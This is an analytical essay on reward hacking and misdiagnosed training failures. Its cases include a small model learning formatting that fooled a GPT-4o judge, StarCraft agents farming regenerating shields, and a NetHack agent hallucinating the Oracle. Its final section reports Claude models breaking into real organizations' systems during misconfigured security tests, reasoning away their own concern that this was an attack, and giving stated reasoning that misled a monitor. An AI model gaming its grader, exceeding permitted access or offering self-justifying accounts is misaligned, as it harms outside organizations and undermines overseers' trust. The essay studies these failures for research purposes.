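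Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when the creature is clearly relevant (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The instruction could suppress the words without changing what the model had learned. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

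For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out data containing the creature words. The filter may not remove all of the tendency. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model instructed to hold some trait writes short answers to ordinary prompts. A keyword filter and a language-model judge remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait, but training on the remaining answers can still pass the trait on. Such methods worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behavior, and a fondness for goblins looks more like a preference. However, Ye and colleagues were searching for datasets with hidden effects and tested them mainly on a small model, so ordinary filtered data may be much safer.

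Bogdanovici notes in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that "goblin" is funny and easy to search for, but that the same training could have spread sentence patterns, kinds of humor or ways of arguing that no word search would find. OpenAI's evidence can't rule this out. Reading the training data might not reveal it either. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets that Ye and colleagues made, they picked out a side effect correctly in only 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

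### The missing training run

OpenAI's diagnosis is probably right, because the reward favored outputs that mentioned creatures and the habit was strongest where that reward applied. But the comparisons by personality, by reward and over time are all correlational, and the post doesn't report a run that removed only the reward.

Such a run would have to start from a copy of the model saved before the model began mentioning goblins more often, because removing the reward later would not undo what it had already learned. OpenAI could train two copies on the same tasks, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and count mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt. If mentions increased only in the copy trained with the reward, the reward caused the increase. Repeating both runs with filtered fine-tuning data would show how much the reused text added. OpenAI's actual repair changed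 the reward and the data together, so even if the goblins disappeared, OpenAI could not tell which change had worked.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. They also note that the cause of an older tic, the overuse of words such as "delve", is still unsettled, though preference training is a plausible contributor. OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, could examine the rewards directly.

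### Did the model game anything?

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the reward signal "faulty". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the code departed from its design, so this was probably not an implementation bug. The design rewarded a playful style and unintentionally gave extra reward to one form of playfulness.

Whether that makes the behavior specification gaming depends on where the goblin appears. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies the usual definition to written grading rules, which a response can follow literally while missing their intended meaning. A single goblin in a Nerdy answer hardly fits that definition, because the prompt asked for playful language and the answer used it. Repeated goblins are closer to gaming, because they kept earning reward after they had stopped being charming. A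 reward that scores each answer separately can't detect the same joke in thousands of others.

Without the Nerdy prompt, mentioning goblins earned the model no Nerdy reward. Unless another reward also favored goblins, the model was carrying over a style it had learned in another setting in those answers, rather than gaming its rewards. A search for a loophole in the rewards for ordinary conversations would therefore probably find nothing.

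## A small model that learned to please its judge, 2026

Unlike ChatGPT's goblins, which never showed up in a test score, the problem Jinyan Su describes in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) first appeared as a test score that rose implausibly high.

Su wanted a mix of rewards that would teach language models to decline unanswerable questions without making them worse at mathematics or factual questions. The project tried four mixes on each of four models, for a total of 16 training runs, all using GRPO. For factual questions, the reward came from a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it marked the response correct and 0 otherwise. The factual training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

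Su also tested the models on 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. No run trained on that set. Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, trained only on HotpotQA. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked about 5 percent of its SimpleQA responses correct. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score rose to about 95 percent, and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30 percent to about the same level.

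### What could have caused the jump

The model might really have become better at recalling facts. It might have seen the test answers in pretraining and learned to use them. The grading code might have contained an error, or GPT-4o's grades might have been inconsistent. Or the model might have learned to write in a way that led the judge to accept wrong answers. Each explanation predicts different results for the tests that Su then ran.

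| Explanation | Right answers in the responses | Grading the same responses again | Adding formatting to another model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real learning | More than before | Same grades | No change |
| Leaked test answers | More than before | Same grades | No change |
| Error in the grading code | No more than before | Mostly the same grades | Depends on the error |
| Noisy judge | No more than before | Different grades | No consistent change |
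| Judge exploited through formatting | No more than before | Mostly the same grades | Higher scores |
| What Su found | 10 in 150, against 12 before training | 95–97% got the same grade five times | Starting model gained 12.0 points |

Real learning was unlikely from the start. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models without search tools. GPT-4o answered 34.4 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3 percent. Practicing on different questions would not have taught a model with 4 billion parameters facts such as Racim's birthday, so it was not going to reach 95 percent that way.

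Leaked test data was a more plausible explanation. Epoch AI's page on *SimpleQA Verified* notes a suspicion that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, another model in the same family, is contaminated on this test set.

There was also some reason to trust the grader. Su had taken its instructions from OpenAI's original SimpleQA test. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two grades. But those responses came from models that had not been trained against the grader.

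### Searching for the right answers

Su first checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the model's SimpleQA responses correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. Converting the post's percentages into counts shows that the model had learned very little.

| Responses to 150 questions | Before training | After training |
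|---|---|---|
| Marked correct, reference answer present | 7 | 7 |
| Marked correct, reference answer absent | 1 | 40 |
| Not marked correct, reference answer present | 5 | 3 |
| Not marked correct, reference answer absent | 137 | 100 |

The whole increase consists of responses without the reference answer. This counts against real learning and leaked data alike, since a model that knew the answers would have written them down. (The post's summary gives 6.7 percent as the share of "correct" responses that contained the answer. Its table shows that 6.7 percent is the share of all responses. Among those marked correct, the share is 7 in 47, or about 15 percent.)

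Text matching makes mistakes. The answer key for the longitude of Lilongwe accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, so matching the exact figure would miss a correct answer of 33.77. Matching can also count a response that mentions the right name but then chooses another. But the same method found only one unmatched "correct" response before training, so missed matches probably don't explain the 40 found afterward. The trained model also wrote longer responses, which were more likely to include the right words by accident.

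### Grading the same responses again

Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times to test whether it graded consistently. The SimpleQA scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 percent, with a mean of 33.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9. On the two test sets, 95 to 97 percent of responses got the same grade every time.

So random grading didn't produce the high score. But repetition can't show that the grades are right, because a judge with a consistent bias will repeat its mistakes. Repetition can even draw attention away from those mistakes. Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the same OpenAI grader by grading each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and reading the ones whose grades varied most. This is a sensible way to find responses that a judge grades inconsistently, but it could easily miss those it consistently overrates.

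Repeated grading doesn't rule out an error in the grading code either, since the same error would recur each time. For example, the code might search the judge's reply for "correct", which also appears inside "incorrect". That error would have inflated the scores of all 16 runs, but the other 15 looked normal. An error triggered only by headers or long responses would be much harder to exclude. Su doesn't report checking for one, which would have meant reading what the code sent to GPT-4o for some of the 40 responses and what GPT-4o wrote back.

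### Changing the format

On HotpotQA, 59 percent of the trained model's responses contained Markdown headers, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run, and 55 percent had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13 percent. The responses also had more bold text and bullet points. Their extra length alone would be weak evidence of specification gaming, because GRPO's division by length can also lengthen wrong answers.

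These counts show what changed but not whether it affected the grades. Su therefore had GPT-4o add structure, headers and bullets to existing responses without changing the answers, then regraded them. A second round used a newer OpenAI model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)".

| Responses from | Test set | Original score | Change after GPT-4o reformatted | Change after the newer model reformatted |
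|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Model trained on a mix of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| Model trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| Starting model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Model trained on a mix of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| Model trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | −4.0 | −5.3 |

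Su calls this test the "smoking gun" and concludes that GPT-4o is biased toward structured formatting. On this account, the exploiting model "barely moves" because its style already suits the judge about as well as possible. Three of the model's four results fit that description. Su doesn't explain the fourth in the post, a gain of 10.0 points that is nearly as large as the starting model's.

I also doubt that the test held the content fixed. GPT-4o can answer about 50 of the 150 questions correctly. The starting model's gain of 12.0 points is 18 responses, so GPT-4o could have produced it by correcting some wrong answers while reformatting them, despite its instructions. GPT-5 and o3 can each answer about half the questions correctly, which might be why the second round produced larger gains. Running the reference match on the reformatted responses would have settled this. If the starting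 model's 12 matches had stayed at 12, the gain would have come from the presentation.

Even at face value, general formatting explains less than half of the exploit. It raised the starting model's score from 5.3 to 17.3 percent, while training raised it to 31.3 percent. The invented "Key context" sections may account for some of the rest. They are content rather than formatting, because they surround a wrong answer with claims that seem to support it. Su could learn more from the reverse test, using a simple script to strip the headers from the trained model's responses, then removing the context sections too, and measuring how far the score fell each time.

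*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) finds that formatting bias is common but that GPT-4o has less of it than most judges. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. He measured bias as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so a fair judge would score zero.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for longer answers |
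|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o may behave differently in the two settings, because Soumik's judges chose the better of two answers without a reference, while Su's judge compared one answer with an answer key. Still, the result makes it less likely that GPT-4o generally favors answers with headers, and more likely that Qwen3-4B found something more specific.

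### Two different sizes for the same exploit

The curve that alarmed Su peaks near 95 percent, but all the tests used responses that scored 31.3 percent on SimpleQA and 50.7 percent on HotpotQA. The post says only that the lower numbers come from a fixed set of 150 questions at the end of training and are "cleaner". A different choice of questions can't explain the difference, because a score of 31 percent on 150 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

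The behavior may have partly faded by the end of training, or the evaluations during training may have used different settings. Those evaluations may also have used different grading code, in which case a coding error could have produced part of the peak. The tests are good evidence that the judge accepted many wrong answers from the final snapshot, but they don't directly explain the 95 percent.

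### Why unseen questions gave no protection

Testing on questions the model has never seen guards against memorization, but not against a style that leads the grader to accept wrong answers. In Su's runs, GPT-4o graded both the training and test responses, so a style that misleads it in training works on new questions too.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks a judge's pass rate into parts that make this clear. If *a* is the share of responses that are right, *t* the chance that the judge accepts a right one and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

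share marked correct = a·t + (1 − a)·f

If matching the reference answer counts as correct, the trained model's score in Su's snapshot is 0.067 × 0.70 + 0.933 × 0.286 ≈ 0.313. *f* rose from 1 in 138 (0.7 percent) before training to 40 in 140 (28.6 percent) afterward. Testing on new questions would show whether a rise in *a* was genuine, but detecting a rise in *f* requires a different grading method.

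Zhou produced this failure under controlled conditions. Qwen3 models answered grade-school math problems and were rewarded according to their own verdicts about which answers were right. A separate check, hidden from the judge, compared each answer with the answer key. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from writing out their reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed near 20 percent. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the gap between the judge and the key hardly changed, which is strong evidence that training against the judge had widened it. Su could run a similar control by training Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA with the reference match as its reward.

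Using another company's model as the test judge would help, but probably not enough. A Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48 to 57 percent, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76 to 92 percent, though neither was used in the training. A panel that required three judges to agree still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou's judges had no reference answer, so these figures may overstate the problem for a judge like Su's. Zhou also found that the accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, so a team that watched only for headers and length would have missed them.

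### Why it happened in one run

A model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces responses that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted habits of giving such responses in a small model. They multiplied how often the model showed each habit by how often the judge accepted it, and found that the habit with the highest product took over first. Habits took over only on hard questions, where GRPO gives an accepted response a large advantage because most of the others in its group fail.

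Su's other runs may have looked normal because their models rarely wrote in the style that fooled GPT-4o. The mixed runs drew at most 45 percent of their training data from HotpotQA, so the style had fewer chances to earn reward. But Su doesn't report repeating the anomalous run with a different random seed, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Steady doubling can produce a rise this sudden. If the winning style starts in 0.2 percent of responses and its share doubles every 50 steps, it appears in about 3 percent after 200 steps, which is easy to miss, and in about half after 400. A useful skill could spread the same way, so an abrupt rise is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the model is cheating.

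### A new judge

If the grading code had no bugs, the fault was in the design, which rewarded the model for GPT-4o's approval as a substitute for correctness. In that case, the objective was misspecified and the model's behavior was reward hacking.

Su replaced the long grading instructions, which included worked examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt for judging whether the two answers mean the same thing. The new judge also runs at temperature 0 instead of 0.5 and can write at most 4 tokens instead of 10. Su has since trained many more models and seen no further reward hacking.

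That is encouraging, but the post doesn't give a number for "many more" runs. Twelve of the original 16 runs included the HotpotQA reward, and one of them went wrong. If each new run had the same 1-in-12 risk, ten new runs would all look normal about 42 percent of the time, even with the old judge. It would take about 35 runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

The success also doesn't show which change mattered. Temperature is an unlikely candidate, because the old judge gave nearly all responses the same grade every time. The prompt is the more likely one, and Su could test it easily by regrading the saved responses with only the prompt changed.

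The new judge grades both training and evaluation, as the old one did. If a model gradually learned to exploit it, the rising score could be mistaken for progress. Running the reference match throughout training would show whether the number of right answers was rising too.

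## StarCraft and NetHack agents: flawed score or flawed game software?

Su could test GPT-4o's grading separately from the model it graded. When an agent plays a computer game, the same software often simulates the world and keeps the score, so it is harder to tell whether the simulation or the scoring is flawed. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, has had one example of each.

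*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019) presents a benchmark for studying cooperation in small battles. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in scripted AI commands the whole opposing army. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes the usual reward, which is proportional to the damage the agents inflict, plus 10 points for each enemy they defeat and 200 for winning. The total is then scaled so that the maximum is 20.

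### Repeated rewards for the same shield

Some of the enemies are Protoss, a race whose units have shields. Attackers have to use up the shield before they can reduce a unit's health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the shield regenerates after a period without combat. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have killed a Protoss unit, they learned to let its shield recover and then attack it again, because the reward counted the new damage too.

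In an invented example, an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points. Killing it at once earns 150 points for damage and 10 for the kill, before scaling. If the agents first strip the shield and let it recover four times, they earn another 200 points, as much as for winning the battle. They may still win before time runs out, in which case they lose no points by delaying.

StarCraft shields are meant to regenerate, and the code rewarded damage as the designers had specified, so neither the game nor the code had malfunctioned. The designers wrongly assumed that more damage meant more progress toward winning, so the objective was misspecified, much as in CoastRunners. The problem might have been visible in the scores. If the maximum of 20 counts each shield only once, a rollout that scores 25 must include damage to regenerated shields.

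### Winning by leaving the battlefield

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues about the other behavior, which appeared in early experiments without reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate steps such as damage). Rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the games, it found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, at which point StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them.

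Without shaping, the reward presumably depended on winning, which is what the team wanted. The agents really did win, but they had not fought for their wins. This was an environment fault, because the designers wrongly assumed that the software would keep the agents in control of their units throughout the battle.

The reward curve might also have been a clue. The same built-in AI commanded the enemy, so an agent that handed its units over to that AI should win about half the time if the armies and difficulty settings were equal. A curve that climbs quickly and then stalls near 50 percent would therefore be suspicious. A direct test is to write a script that walks every unit out of the area at once. If the script wins as often as the trained agents, their win rate is no evidence that they have learned to fight.

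Watching the games showed that something was wrong, but video alone might not have revealed the cause. Units that retreat and then fight well could be carrying out a clever tactic, or another program could have taken control of them. A log of which program issued each command would distinguish the two.

Both accounts are recollections, and neither includes figures. The order of events is also unclear, though the diagnoses don't depend on it. Dharna and colleagues place the handoff after the team had patched the shield exploit, while Foerster places it in the first experiments.

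### Does the repair decide the category?

Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the handoff by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could not intervene. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the behavior as exploiting the reward function if Samvelyan's team had instead penalized the agents when the built-in AI took over.

Classifying by repair makes some sense because it directs attention to what a team can change. But turning off shield regeneration would have stopped the agents from farming damage without any change to the reward. By the same reasoning, the shield case would then count as an environment fault, even though regenerating shields are a normal part of StarCraft. Both behaviors could swap categories even if every rollout stayed the same.

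Teams often choose a repair because it is convenient. A team that can't edit the game software can still add a penalty, so two teams with the same problem could report different causes if they infer the cause from the repair. This method also can't provide a diagnosis before the investigator chooses a repair, which is when the investigator needs one.

Changing the boundary is a better repair for the handoff than penalizing agents for leaving the area. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, the built-in AI wins half the time, and the partly trained agents win 5 percent of the time. Leaving is then worth 0.45 points more than staying, so a penalty of 0.2 would not stop it. Changing the boundary avoids having to choose a penalty size. It also closes the loophole for other researchers, who may use the benchmark with different rewards, while a penalty in one team's reward would protect only that team.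 *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, tests its method with both frequent and sparse rewards.

A better test is to replace the reward, at least on paper, with the plainest statement of the goal and check whether the behavior still earns reward. If only winning earns reward, agents gain nothing by letting shields regenerate, so the fault was in the score. They still gain by leaving the battlefield, which makes that a software fault. If nobody had thought the agents could lose control of their units, the written design did not require them to keep it. Adding that requirement afterward, on the grounds that it was part of the real goal, would remove the gain from leaving, but it would just relabel the software fault as a reward fault.

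### A hallucinated Oracle

In one NetHack task, the goal was clear but the code that checked for success was not good enough. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that draws its map with text symbols, and researchers train agents on a version called the NetHack Learning Environment. Meta AI's *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes the task as reaching the Oracle, a landmark several levels down.

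Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues' *Motif* (2023) combined the reward for NetHack's Oracle task with a second reward based on a language model's preferences. Llama 2 compared pairs of in-game messages, such as "You kill the newt!" and "It's solid stone", and chose the one that suggested better progress. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to guide the agent. The agent completed the task about 30 percent of the time, though Dharna and colleagues later put the figure at 40 percent. No previous method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

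Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It waited until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. While hallucinating, the player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent stood next to a monster without attacking until the monster appeared as the Oracle, and the environment marked the task complete.

D'Oro's forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* explains that the code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent's symbol on the map, not which creature was really there. The written task was to reach the Oracle, so this was an implementation bug. One could also call it an environment fault, because the check came with the game environment, but either way the goal didn't need rewriting.

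A reader of the post noticed that the explanation didn't add up. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so if each turn shows a random one, an agent would need about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30 percent chance of seeing the Oracle:

1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.30

A beginning character would be unlikely to survive that long. The reader suggested that the check might accept any creature drawn as "@", in which case standing next to a shopkeeper would be easier. One of the project's two lead authors looked again and confirmed that the check was specific to the Oracle. But pressing "Enter" changed the hallucination without advancing game time, so the agent could keep pressing it until the Oracle appeared, and the monster couldn't attack. On the reader's assumptions, 1,000 presses would give it about a 93 percent chance.

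Watching the agent revealed the trick, but finding the keypress that made it practical took a calculation and a closer look at the agent's actions. The keypress would be harmless if the game checked the creature's real identity, since hallucinating doesn't change what is there.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the task, which counted as complete only if the agent was next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on this version could still complete it, though less often. This is stronger evidence than either StarCraft account provides, because the team changed the check and trained again. It also shows that the method could teach the intended skill, so the original result wasn't entirely due to the bug.

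NetHack's score, by contrast, can reward the wrong thing even when the software works. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that monsters keep appearing, so the possible score is unlimited and an agent that maximized it would never finish the game. It proposes rewarding the agent for each new map tile it sees, because the number of tiles is finite. The score also favors killing the player's own pet. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4 percent of the time, while agents trained only on a language model's preferences did so 33.4 percent of the time.

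### Why weaker agents never found the bug

The faulty check would have rewarded any agent that hallucinated an Oracle, but most agents could not do this. An agent had to survive for thousands of steps, find and kill a particular monster, eat it, and then avoid attacking the next one. The task's own reward did not help agents learn these steps, because they received it only at the end. In Klissarov and colleagues' comparisons, agents trained on that reward alone made no meaningful progress, and neither did agents given standard exploration bonuses.

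The language model's preferences rewarded some of the skills needed for the trick. The messages it rated highest included reports of kills and offers to eat a corpse. An agent trained only on those preferences had no incentive to hallucinate an Oracle, and an agent trained only on the task reward wasn't able to. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the trick appeared only when they combined the two rewards.

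Even then, the exploit didn't always appear. When the team reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without much changing their meaning, the new agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle, although the faulty check was still there. A long record of genuine successes, or of failures, is therefore weak evidence that a success check works. The agents may have been too weak to find the flaw, or may have happened to learn something else first.

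To test the check without training an agent, a developer can place a character next to an ordinary monster, make the character hallucinate, and see whether the task ends. The hard part is thinking of hallucination. A capable agent can help because its search may reach situations that nobody thought to test.

### Q*bert's million points

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy in *Back to Basics*. This method makes many random variations of a network, plays the game with each, and combines the best ones. One agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The researchers called this an in-game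 bug but said they didn't know its cause.

The same network triggered the glitch in only 8 of 30 evaluation runs, which differed only in their starting conditions, and scored low in the other 22. Someone who watched one random run would have had a 27 percent chance of seeing the glitch, and someone who watched five would have had about a 79 percent chance. It makes more sense to watch the highest-scoring runs first. The average was 263,242 points, about 20 times the best result of the rival method in the same comparison, but the standard deviation was 433,050. Because the score can't fall below zero, a spread that wide means a few very high scores are pulling up the average.

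The agent had played a home version of an arcade game through an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The bug could have come from the original arcade game, the home version, or the emulator, and each possibility leads to a different prediction.

| Source of the bug | On a real home console | On the arcade machine |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | No glitch | No glitch |
| Home version | Glitch | No glitch |
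| Original arcade game | Glitch, if the home version copied the bug | Glitch |

Many players first suspected the emulator. In LS650's forum thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), one asked whether "faulty emulation" was more likely than a trick nobody had seen. Kotaku Australia reported that players had reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted runs, but players usually make those in an emulator, so the runs don't rule out an emulator bug. There is better evidence in mckafka99's thread *Qbert infinite points* (2018). One player there remembered the same bug from playing the home version years before. Another posted a video and reported reproducing the bug on a console by following the agent's pattern, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving.

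That makes the home version the most likely source. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* (2018), Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade original, said "This certainly doesn't look right" but doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. He also said he didn't know the home version's code, so his comment is an informed guess about the arcade game and doesn't explain what happened in the home version. Nobody in these accounts reports trying the moves on an arcade machine.

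In 2020 a player in LS650's thread proposed an explanation for the endless bonus. The home version stores the countdown for the end-of-level bonus in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid. If an enemy ends the level in a row that doesn't exist, its position might keep overwriting the countdown, which would then never reach zero. The player called this only a theory and had not checked it by inspecting the memory while the glitch was running.

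Chrabaszcz and colleagues found another strategy in the same game that didn't need such an error. The agent jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had lost, so it could do this indefinitely. The flaw was in using the score to measure good play if the game's designers meant enemies to follow the player over the edge, and in the game itself if they didn't.

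Nobody is likely to fix the million-point glitch by reissuing a cartridge from the 1980s, so researchers would probably end the rollout when the bonus runs too long, or stop counting the points. Classifying the glitch by its repair would make it an environment fault if they ended the rollout and a reward flaw if they stopped counting the points, although the bug in the cartridge would be the same.

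## Claude in misconfigured security tests: a diagnosis revised, 2026

The boundary fault in StarCraft and the faulty check in NetHack explained most of the behavior researchers had seen in those cases. In July 2026 Anthropic found an environment fault in a set of security tests and treated it as the main reason its models had attacked real organizations, but six weeks later it concluded that the models had also been at fault.

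The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the internet reachable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had entered real organizations' systems.

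Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after its target shut down, and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

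In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told there was no internet, and they wrote that what they found was part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so those details didn't clearly show that a target was real.

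One fact in the July report already fit this account poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way out of this concern, partly because it took the systems' date of 2026, which was the correct year, as a sign that the environment was staged.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) revised the diagnosis. It found that the models showed biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic now thinks its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It involved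 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The same evidence without the context

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly labeled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in three places, about 1 percent of the actions Anthropic counted. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation in 72 percent, and in 27 percent it didn't address whether the internet was real or simulated.

Anthropic then showed each tool output (the text a command returned) on its own to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, so the model could recognize the signs.

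The gap between 1 and 79 percent overstates the bias, though. Anthropic asked the fresh instances a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The fresh instances also hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet, and a sensible agent would give that statement some weight. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is four times as likely to come from the real internet. After one output, a simulation is still about 25 times as likely. After four independent outputs, the real internet is more likely, by 256 to 99. Four would not be enough in practice, because a good simulation would fake many things at once, so the outputs aren't independent. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and given the prompt, its early dismissals are much easier to excuse than its late ones.

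The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether its internet access was real. It read 31 percent of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a fresh instance read 66 percent as real. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

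The model's stated reasoning misled an automated monitor as well as the July review. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behavior in recorded runs. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when the transcript included the reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed it and left only the messages, commands and results.

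### Asking the model

Anthropic also paused the recorded runs at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled the answers. Just after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence that the systems were real had been growing.

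Some of that decline may be due to compaction, in which the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript of a long run with a summary. The rate fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40 percent after the second, so it probably depended in part on what each summary happened to keep.

The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers, but did so in 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent.

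A model's admissions need as much caution as its denials, because a model that agrees with a leading question hasn't necessarily reported why it acted. In 75 percent of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorized to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The internal research model conceded at least some bias in every answer, but the question had already described how its reasoning was biased.

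### Editing what the model saw

In resampling, an investigator restarts the model from a chosen point in a recorded rollout, often after editing the evidence it sees, and checks whether its actions change. This method doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. If a false belief caused an attack, evidence against the belief should make the attack less common.

Gerson and Aditya used a simpler form of the method to study why models cheat at board games. They define the effect of an action Aᵢ on some outcome *m*, such as whether the model cheats, as

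E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

The first term is the average outcome when the model restarts just after the action, and the second is the average when it restarts just before. OpenAI's o3 was more likely to cheat after it had tried and failed to read its opponent's source code, although it had learned nothing from the attempt. The method can therefore find a cause without showing how that cause works.

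Anthropic edited the evidence instead. The table shows how often each model went on to act against its target.

| Model | Edit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
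| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The signs of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of samples, but its actions didn't change. This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis, which assumed the model attacked because it thought everything was simulated.

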